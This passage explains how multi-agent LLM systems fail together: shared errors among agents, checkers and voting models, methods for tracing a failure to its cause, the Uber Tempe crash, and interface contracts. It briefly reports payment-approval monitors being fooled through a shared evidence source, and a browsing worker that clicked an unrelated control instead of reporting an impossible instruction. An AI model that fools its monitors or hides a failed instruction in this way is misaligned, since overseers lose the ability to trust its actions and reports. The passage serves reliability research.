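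When the two agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. This *co-failure* was less common when they ran on different models, but still far more common than it would be if the agents failed independently.

Ministral-8b is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for gemma-3-12b-it. Those extra failures lower the percentage in the last column without making the agents' failures any less connected, so the lower percentage doesn't show that a model from the same company is a better partner than one from a different company.

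The *odds ratio* is less sensitive to this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so a ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio was about 784 when both agents used the same model, 131 when they used different models from the same company, and 107 when their models came from different companies. The last two don't differ significantly. In two further arrangements, using a different model also reduced the association, but changing the company as well had no consistent effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that each change would reduce the association. They disclose that they switched to the odds ratio for this comparison only after seeing the results.

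Some of these joint failures may have occurred because the first agent's mistakes caused the second agent's during the handover, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the two further arrangements, the agents received each mission separately and never saw one another's work, yet their failures still coincided far more often than chance would predict.

The 90% figure gives a sense of what a backup is worth. Suppose two copies of a model each fail on 10% of tasks, and let *x* be the share on which both fail. At least one fails on 0.20 − *x*, so

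*x* = 0.90 × (0.20 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 9.5%. Someone who had multiplied the failure rates would expect 1%. The second copy would rescue only one task in 200.

This illustration assumes the overlap stays at 90% as failures become rarer, which may not be true. In another test, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the first agent's model with the much stronger grok-4.5. The first agent then failed on 1.7% of missions and the second on 5.9%. Of the missions where at least one agent failed, both failed on 29%. The odds ratio stayed very high, but it is based on only 33 joint failures.

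The main experiment used mid-sized open models that failed on more than a third of fairly routine tasks, so it doesn't establish how often two copies of a leading model fail together. It also included only one replacement from the same company and one from another. Both replacements were trained differently from the original, and at least ministral-8b also differed in ability. A fairer test of diversity would compare different models with equal failure rates, which Bhardwaj and colleagues list as future work.

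### Checkers that miss the same errors

The 90% doesn't directly measure how well a model checks its own copy, because failing at a task is different from failing to notice someone else's mistake. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a firm needs to know how often the checker accepts the worker's actual errors. The law firm could measure this by having lawyers read 500 summaries. If 14.5% are wrong, that gives about 72 errors to show the checker. A measured catch rate of 80% would then be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell an 80% checker from a 20% one.

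A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each stop 80% of wrong summaries independently, the share of contracts with a wrong summary falls from 14.5% to 2.9% after the first checker and to 0.58% after the second. If the second checker misses the same errors as the first, the share stays at 2.9%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what happens between these extremes. In one example, half of all answers are correct, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and no check rejects a correct answer. The system releases an answer only if every check accepts it. After five independent checks, 99.8% of released answers would be correct. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the checks, the figure is 95.3%, so the share of released answers that are wrong is about 20 times what independence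 predicts. Each check removes the errors that are easiest to spot, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly ones that similar checks have already missed. If some errors get past every check of this kind, adding more such checks will not remove them.

Han's figures come from a mathematical model and simulated data, but language models do have such blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges.

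Using a different model as the second checker may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to Song's logs, a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer and not from the difference between the models. Planted errors may also leave out the mistakes a model is most likely to overlook, which are its own. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

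Another option is to change what the checker can see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of monitors that approve payments, where every reliable way of fooling the monitors went through a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best equally safe vote-counting rule. For the law firm, this suggests giving the checker the original contract, so it can also catch clauses the extractor dropped.

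### Votes among different models

Some systems run several models on the same task and take the majority answer. If 15 models were each right on 75% of questions and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models can also outvote a strong one, so the shared errors don't account for the whole gap.

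Voting worked better in a small test in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026). Three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and listed the hazard statements, and each model did this ten times per chemical. On chemicals with two or more statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The majority vote was wrong once in 70.

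The vote protected the system from its two weaker members but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. It worked well partly because Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, though they would have done so on about three runs if their failures were independent. This doesn't show that different models avoid each other's errors. Of the seven chemicals, Gemini failed on only one and Qwen on three others, and such a lack of overlap would happen by chance more than half the time.

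The step that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails with probability *v*, and the models' answers would produce a wrong result with probability *w*, the system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*w*.

Extra models can reduce *w*, but the total can't fall below *v*. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if *v* were 5%, the vote would lose most of its advantage over even the second-best model. The one wrong result in their test came from this step. A call to Gemini had failed, and the program went ahead with the two remaining answers, one of which was incomplete.

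Results on how far models from different companies share errors vary greatly with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but 0.77 is far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical of human forecasters. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether agents' work met listed requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding, because some models applied the requirements more strictly than others. A firm therefore can't tell from the company names alone whether two checkers will catch each other's mistakes.

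### Using measurements of joint success

The earlier bounds are wide because they use only each stage's own success rate. Measuring how often stages succeed together narrows them. Suppose three stages are each right on 60% of tasks. From those figures alone, all three could be right together on anything from 0% to 60% of tasks. If tests also show that every pair is right together on 46.5% of tasks, the range for all three narrows to between 33% and 46.5%.

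All three can't be right more often than any two of them, so the upper bound falls to 46.5%. For the lower bound, consider the 60% of tasks on which stage 1 is right. Within them are the 46.5% on which stages 1 and 2 are right and the 46.5% on which stages 1 and 3 are right. Two groups of that size can't fit into 60% without overlapping by at least

46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33%,

and on the overlap all three stages are right.

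Bhardwaj and colleagues use a computer to do this for larger systems. With four workers, there are 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds the probabilities of those patterns that make complete success least likely while still matching the measurements, within a margin for sampling error. This gives a lower bound on reliability that holds with 95% confidence, whatever the dependence between the workers.

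They tried it on four workers running the same model on the same 717 missions. From the success rates of single workers and pairs, the program could certify that all four succeed on at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this floor to 41.16%. All four workers actually succeeded on 53.28% of the missions, so the true floor can't be far above that.

Counting those complete successes directly would have been simpler and would have given an ordinary 95% lower bound of about 50%. The method is therefore most useful when nobody has run the whole chain but smaller groups of its components have run together. It also becomes impractical for long chains, because each extra component doubles the number of patterns. Any such floor applies only to the models and task mix tested, so a firm that updates a model has to measure again.

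If we assume a particular form of dependence and estimate its strength from the data, the resulting reliability estimate depends on the form we assumed. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that a single hidden factor, such as task difficulty, raises or lowers every component's chance of success, and that this factor follows a bell curve. For the three stages above, this model puts the chance of complete success at 39.2%, although the measurements are equally consistent with 33%.

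Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that worse case. They fitted the copula to the simulated results and computed a lower bound that should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of 200 simulations with 250 missions, and in only 1% with 2,000 missions. The extra data shrank the margin for sampling error but not the six-point gap between the assumed model and the truth, so the bound was wrong more often. When the simulated results did follow the copula, the bound was correct 94% to 96% of the time. Someone with only the rates for single stages and pairs couldn't tell the two cases apart. The simulation used the worst pattern that fits the measurements, so it doesn't show how often this problem would occur in real systems.

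A fitted model can still be good enough for choosing between options. Iyengar uses a similar copula to decide how to divide a fixed budget among models, attempts and checks. On tasks not used in the fitting, the chosen plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. If the fitted model overestimates every plan's success rate by five points, it still ranks the best plan first, but a firm that promised its clients the estimated rate would fall five points short.

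### More accurate models with the same blind spots

Beaumaster and Schrater tested whether better models make shared failures unimportant, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Their test used the card game Hanabi, in which players cooperate by giving hints about one another's cards. In their version, each of four players interprets hints by one of two conventions, and the others must work out which. A model read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and named each player's convention. Three copies of the model stood in for the three teammates who needed to know that convention.

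The table covers players who received a hint during those two rounds. The last column shows how many independent observers of the same accuracy would all be wrong equally rarely. It is

*n* = ln P(all three wrong) / ln P(one wrong),

which equals 3 if the copies' errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together.

| Three observers | Accuracy of one | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent | Worth how many independent observers |
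|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 82.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The error rate of a single observer fell by nearly two-thirds from GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three observers were wrong fell by less than half. The better models had mostly eliminated the errors on which their copies would have disagreed. When one sample from Opus misread a player, the other three samples did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus reason for longer used 13 times as many tokens but made it no more accurate on these players.

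Teams of different Claude models were less accurate individually than Opus, but their members were all wrong at once slightly less often. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced one of the Claude models, the rate at which all members were wrong stayed at 7.5%. This fits what Bhardwaj and colleagues found, that adding a different model helps whether or not it comes from another company, though GPT-5.4-mini is also the weakest of the five models.

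How much these shared errors matter depends on how many lives a Hanabi team has. Teams can usually survive a few mistakes, and one player who reads a teammate correctly can save a card that the others would have lost. When Beaumaster and Schrater made all observers share the same mistakes without changing their accuracy, teams with two or more lives lost 28% to 36% more of their critical cards. With only one life, a single misreading can end the game, so it also helps to have the mistakes fall on fewer players, and this benefit cancelled out the harm from sharing them.

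In another simulation, shared errors did little harm. A coordinator guessed the hidden rule each of 12 workers followed, then assigned the workers to tasks. Small trained classifiers guessed correctly only 42% to 53% of the time, too rarely to be useful if their errors had been random. Following their guesses still beat leaving the workers alone in 33 of 35 tests, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors led to the harmful kind of wrong assignment. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave similar workers the same wrong label, and its team did better than it would have with independent errors.

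Both settings are artificial, and the researchers chose the hidden facts so that they could score every guess. But the lesson about the consequences of errors applies more widely. Suppose the law firm reviews ten contracts for each company takeover, one summary in ten is wrong, and a single wrong summary delays the deal. If the errors are independent, about 65% of takeovers are delayed. If the errors all fall on the one takeover in ten whose documents are badly scanned, only 10% are delayed. The firm would prefer the second situation, even though its summariser is no more accurate and a second copy of it wouldn't help with the bad scans.

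## Finding which assumption failed

Suppose a client complains that one of the law firm's summaries left out a penalty for late delivery. The extractor may have dropped the penalty because it was in a badly scanned annex. The summariser could still have accurately condensed every clause it received, and the checker, which compared the summary only with the extracted clauses, would have found nothing missing. Repairing the summariser would not fix the error, even though that is where it became visible.

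In longer runs the cause can lie much further back. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 recorded steps, and had people mark the earliest error that mattered and was not later repaired by any agent. That error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and more than 100 steps before the end in 28% of runs. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the price of one night's lodging as the price of two. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but left the lodging total wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses the point where a failure is detected with its cause.

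*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles to finding the cause. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to do harm. It treats the first two as problems that better record-keeping can address. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), recording what each agent received improved the identification of causes in an earlier benchmark by up to 76.5% over recording outputs alone. But people and models often disagree about which step was decisive even when they have the whole record.

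### Replacing one output at a time

A more direct method is to run the chain again with one output corrected:

1. Save what each component received and produced, along with the state of any files and tools.
2. Restore the run to the moment before one output, replay that output unchanged, and let the later components continue. Do this several times and note how often the run now succeeds.
3. Restore the same moment, replace the output with a correct one, and let the later components continue as before, the same number of times.
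4. Compare the two success rates, then repeat the procedure for other outputs.

Nushi and colleagues used the same idea in their captioning study to find the component most worth improving, with people supplying the corrections. For a single failure, "correct" should mean correct for the input the component received. Otherwise the last component always appears to be at fault, because a lawyer who rewrites the final summary removes the failure wherever it began. In the late-delivery case, a faithful summary of the incomplete clauses is still wrong, but a complete list of clauses leads to a good summary, so the failure began with the extractor.

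Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal version. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects the action that agent *i* took at step *t*. That action is a *decisive error* if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several actions qualify, they blame the earliest.

The extractor's faulty output may be one of the errors the firm expected, so finding it doesn't show that an assumption was false. To test whether the summariser's assumption that it had all the clauses also contributed, the firm has to correct that assumption without changing the extractor's output. It could tell the summariser that the annex is missing and run it again. If the summariser then flags the gap, a correct assumption would have prevented the silent failure, though not the extractor's error. If it writes the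 same confident paragraph, the information made no difference.

The unchanged replay in step 2 matters because language models don't behave identically each time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this on agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. They selected 62 failures that the agents made repeatedly. When they restarted these runs from a randomly chosen step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without that comparison, a useless diagnosis would appear to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Canale and Soulis therefore score a correction by

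(success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original action),

using five continuations for each.

The restored state can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Nine of the restored runs diverged from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed.

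Restoring that position removed every divergence. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all agreed. The final scores didn't change in any of these runs, so the divergence may not always matter, but a firm that compares individual steps would want to rule it out.

### When no single replacement settles it

When two errors are each enough to cause the failure, replacing one output at a time can make every component appear to be working correctly. For example, the extractor might drop the penalty clause when the summariser would have left out penalties anyway.

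| Output corrected | Does the summary mention the penalty? |
|---|---|
| Extractor's clauses | No, because the summariser omits it |
| Summariser's summary of what it received | No, because the clause never arrived |
| Both | Yes |

The formal definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoids this result by also correcting the actions that follow the corrected step. Under that definition the extractor would be at fault, while a replay with the firm's actual summariser shows neither component to be at fault. The replay is the better guide to what the firm must repair, but it has to test combinations of corrections. Three outputs can be corrected in seven ways (singly, in pairs or all together), and twenty outputs in more than a million.

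The opposite problem is that several corrections may each work. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one step and supply a replacement action.

| Models | What they changed | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
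|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra | The email, at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Luna | The email, at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | Looked up an order, at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Looked up another order, at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The amount of a refund, at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

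Rewriting the email worked best. Looking up an order nine steps earlier also seems to have helped, but three successes in five continuations against none in five is weak evidence. The last row suggests that chance played a part in the original failure. When the run restarted at the refund with nothing changed, the agent succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it then wrote a new email. Changing the refund made every continuation fail.

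Two agents can also share the blame for a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that told a web-browsing worker to click a control that didn't exist. The worker clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. Either a valid instruction or an honest report might have prevented the failure. The orchestrator's false belief about the page was an ordinary error, but relying on the worker to report an impossible instruction was an interface assumption.

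The failed assumption is also harder to find when components compensate for one another's errors. Correcting one output can cause a new error further on, as it did with the teddy-bear photograph, so the original output may have been wrong even if replacing it doesn't help. While the compensation works, there is no failure to prompt a test.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to look for actions that made success impossible, such as a change to an airline's database that the agent could no longer correct. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still within reach. It could have succeeded by acting differently at that moment or at many earlier points.

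Ma and colleagues' system proposes a cause for a failure, edits the orchestrator's plan or instructions, and runs the task again. It turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at general assistant tasks into successes, and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its proposed causes. For the rest, the re-runs were inconclusive, for example because an edited instruction can't give a worker an ability it lacks.

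### A historical case: the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case is useful here because investigators could reconstruct what passed between two parts of the system, though it is too old to show much about present self-driving cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

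One part of the system classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Another part predicted where the object would go, using the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

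| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
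| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each prediction made some sense given the label and history available at that moment. A bicycle in the next lane usually continues along it. But she was walking across the road, and the system kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. The path predictor relied on the interface assumption that an object's earlier positions stop being relevant when its label changes. That might do little harm if labels rarely changed, but here they changed repeatedly within four seconds.

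The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design suppressed braking for one second. This delay was meant to prevent violent reactions to false alarms and give the human operator time to act, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before impact.

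Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This change resembles the counterfactual test for an interface assumption because it removes the false assumption without requiring a better classifier. According to Uber, the new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). But Uber had also made extensive other changes, so this result doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped. The old design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which might have caused a bad prediction even if the label had stayed the same.

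Other corrections might also have prevented the crash. The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was that the operator was distracted by her phone and not watching the road. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its failure to counter operators' known tendency to stop paying attention when automation seems to work. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It relied on the operator to catch the system's errors, much as the law firm relies on its checker, and that assumption failed in this crash along with the path prediction.

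### Counting types of failure

Reconstructing one crash takes a long investigation, so researchers also read many failed runs and sort them by type. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built one such classification, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts first studied about 150 traces, or records of runs, from five multi-agent frameworks and based the categories on what they saw, which resulted in 14 types of failure. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

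In the latest version, system design problems account for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.35%, and inadequate checking for 23.5%. These categories don't correspond to interface assumptions. For example, the most common type of misalignment is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen without a false belief about another agent. The table regroups the 14 failure types by the counterfactual test, as far as their definitions allow.

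| Is a false interface assumption involved? | MAST types and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%); withholding information another agent needs (0.85%) | 7.65% |
| Sometimes | Incorrect checking (9.1%); missing or incomplete checking (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); departing from a role (1.5%) | 26.9% |
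| Usually not | Repeating steps (15.7%); mismatch of reasoning and action (13.2%); not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%); drifting off the task (7.4%); losing context (2.8%); restarting a conversation (2.2%) | 65.5% |

On this reading, false interface assumptions contributed to between 8% and 35% of the labelled failures. In a clear example, an agent in charge of a phone application had information about the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username. The checking failures are harder to classify. One framework, ChatDev, produced a chess program that broke the rules of chess but passed review because the code compiled. The reviewing agent made an ordinary error by reviewing the program poorly, but the system also treated a passed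 review as evidence that the game worked.

Three experts labelled 15 traces in three rounds of five, revising the definitions after each round. Their reported agreement on those traces was a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures they had marked. The percentages in the table therefore depend mostly on o1's labels.

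The agents ran mainly on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some on small open models such as CodeLlama-7b. Current models probably repeat steps and forget context less often, so the shares aren't reliable estimates for today's systems. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't remove all 14 types. They raised ChatDev's success rates by changing its roles and checks while keeping the same model.

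Even perfect labels would show what happened in a run but not why it failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that checking failures are also common in MAST's successful runs. If a system often skips a check and still succeeds, a skipped check in a failed run may be a coincidence. To find out whether it caused the failure, one would have to restore the check and continue the run.

### Failures in working products

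MAST's traces come from benchmarks, whereas Paul and Nandy studied 150 incidents in software that people were using or developing. They sorted them into 23 types under five headings: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration (28) and integration (24). In 51% of incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong outputs. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

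Many of the incidents involve something other than a false belief about behaviour, such as a format mismatch. Four of the named types are format mismatches (changed schemas, changed output formats, and mismatched data types and text encodings), and together they make up about a fifth of the total. The incident in which a company changed only one side of its search system belongs to the most common type, out-of-date or mismatched indexes, which makes up 10.7% of the total. Paul and Nandy also found that in 34% of incidents, failures in one component grew worse in later ones.

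These figures come from uneven sources. Ninety-seven incidents come from the public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly from the LangChain and LlamaIndex communities. The other 53 come from a small number of companies, whose anonymised reports outsiders cannot easily check. The two researchers reached an agreement of 0.84 on the types after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

The rules for inclusion probably matter more. Each incident needed a documented cause and either a visible effect on users or an alert to the staff on call. This excluded silent failures that nobody noticed and those that engineers noticed but never explained. The true share of silent failures and time to detection are therefore probably higher than 51% and 4.2 days, at least for systems like these. The average may also depend heavily on a few long cases, such as the two that lasted nine and eleven days.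 A difference of 500 to one would still be large even if either figure were considerably wrong, but it would be unwise to apply the exact numbers to another company.

### Asking models to assign the blame

Reading traces is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues built from 127 multi-agent systems. The researchers then asked language models, including GPT-4o and the early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1, to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

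Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When traces. The models found the labelled step 43% to 52% of the time on short traces, which average nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on longer ones, which average 29. The longer set is so small that one trace changes a score by 3.6 percentage points, so the ranking of the models on it means little. *CatchBench* (2026) reports similar accuracy, with GPT-5.5 at 45% and later models still missing about half.

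Accuracy falls further on the much longer traces of *LongRCA Bench*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, found the exact step in 7.6% of them when it read the whole trace at once. A method that first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error, raised this to 24.1%. Checking the instruction is close to what someone looking for a false interface assumption needs, because it distinguishes a worker that made a mistake from one that followed a bad instruction.

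Some of the apparent failure is due to unreliable labels. Pairs of people who annotated the same long trace chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels they trusted and 7% of the uncertain ones.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures have several valid explanations. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code. The researchers found such differences in up to about 60% of cases, and conclude that benchmarks with a single right answer understate what models can do.

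Labels can also make models look better than they are. On the benchmarks that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Another way to get reliable labels is to insert one known error into a successful run. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures created this way. Their causes are certain, but each run has only one planted cause and the runs are much shorter than most real ones, so they leave out many of the cases where blame is hard to assign.

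Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether its correction works, so they don't need labels. The highest-scoring of their 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the unchanged replay. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of agreement, but it came only eighth in repairs. A correction can also work without revealing the original cause, as the rewritten email shows. That may not matter to a firm that mainly wants its system to work, but it matters more to one that wants to prevent the same false assumption from causing a different failure.

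A model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be as good at preventing one. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs in progress and replace at most one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on the failing runs by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 30.6 when it had to act during the run. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read another document or order, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks, so this weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

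## Writing and enforcing interface specifications

Replaying a failed run can show a firm which assumption was false, but by then a client may already have the wrong summary. The firm could instead write its assumptions down before the chain runs, as a *contract* that code can check on every call. A contract states the conditions a component's inputs must meet and the conditions its output must then meet, whether or not the component understands them.

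### Message types and checks on meaning

The weakest interface contracts specify only the format of a message. Suppose the law firm's summariser must return a party's name as text, its liability limit as a number, and the clause the limit came from. A program that checks types will reject "about half a million" as the limit, but it will accept $500,000 even if an amendment raised the limit to $800,000.

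A check on meaning could also require the amount to appear in the extracted clauses. That would stop an invented figure, but the outdated $500,000 would pass because it is in the original contract. The check could catch it only if the extractor marked which clauses the amendment replaced and the check used those marks.

Paul and Nandy tested both kinds of check by injecting faults into a test system with six components, including a document search, a language model and an orchestrator. They used 23 faults, one for each type in their classification of incidents, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each remedy. Typed interfaces removed 92% of integration failures. Checks on meaning, such as whether a tool's result fell in the expected range or whether an answer addressed the original question, caught 81% of the errors that had passed format validation.

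The 92% covers only integration failures, which made up 16% of the incidents Paul and Nandy had collected. At the same success rate, typed interfaces would have prevented about 15% of all incidents. Even that may be too high, because about a fifth of the integration incidents came from exhausted rate limits, which a message type can't prevent. Well-formed outputs with the wrong meaning appeared in 22% of incidents.

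Paul and Nandy call their figures indicative because they come from one system under controlled conditions. The researchers also chose both the faults and the remedies, so the checks may work better on these faults than on unforeseen ones.

### Requirements before a call and promises after it

In 1992 Bertrand Meyer described *design by contract*, a method in which each part of a program has *preconditions*, which must hold before it runs, and *postconditions*, which must hold afterwards. The usual notation is

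{P} C {Q},

meaning that if P holds before the component C runs, Q holds when it finishes. For a program that computes square roots, P is that the input is not negative, and Q is that the result multiplied by itself gives the input. A caller that supplies −4 has broken P and can't complain about the result.

A programmer can sometimes prove from ordinary code that Q will hold. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that nobody can do this for a language model's output, so Q holds reliably only where the surrounding program checks it.

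Some contracts for agents check very little. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a contract lists a role's name and the documents that role needs and must produce. A reviewer, for example, must produce a review log, but a log that approves broken code would satisfy that requirement.

Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, describes a fuller version, a layer of software around each model call. It works as follows:

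1. Check that the input has the right type.
2. Check the preconditions and, if the developer allows it, have a model repair an input that fails.
3. Have the model generate an output.
4. Check the output's type and the postconditions. If a check fails, send the model the error messages from this and earlier attempts and let it try again.
5. If no attempt passes, return either a safe default or an unchecked output.

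The last step keeps the system running, but a downstream component that relies on the postconditions may then receive an output that failed them, with nothing to distinguish it from one that passed. The layer should at least attach a warning to such outputs. Leoveanu-Condrei presents a design but reports no experiment, so the design's effect on error rates is unknown.

Retries can also weaken an imperfect check. Suppose the summariser always gets a particular contract wrong, and the firm's checker stops 80% of wrong summaries. If each new version independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that a wrong summary passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Limiting the summariser to two attempts reduces that chance to 36%.

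Many developers already put checks around model calls, but these checks seldom cover everything the program needs. Weng and colleagues examined 496 model calls in the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems. To find missing checks, they needed a standard independent of the code. They had one AI agent describe the job of each call. A second, which never saw the code, used that description to work out what conditions the job required. A third listed the conditions the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. People reviewed the results of every stage.

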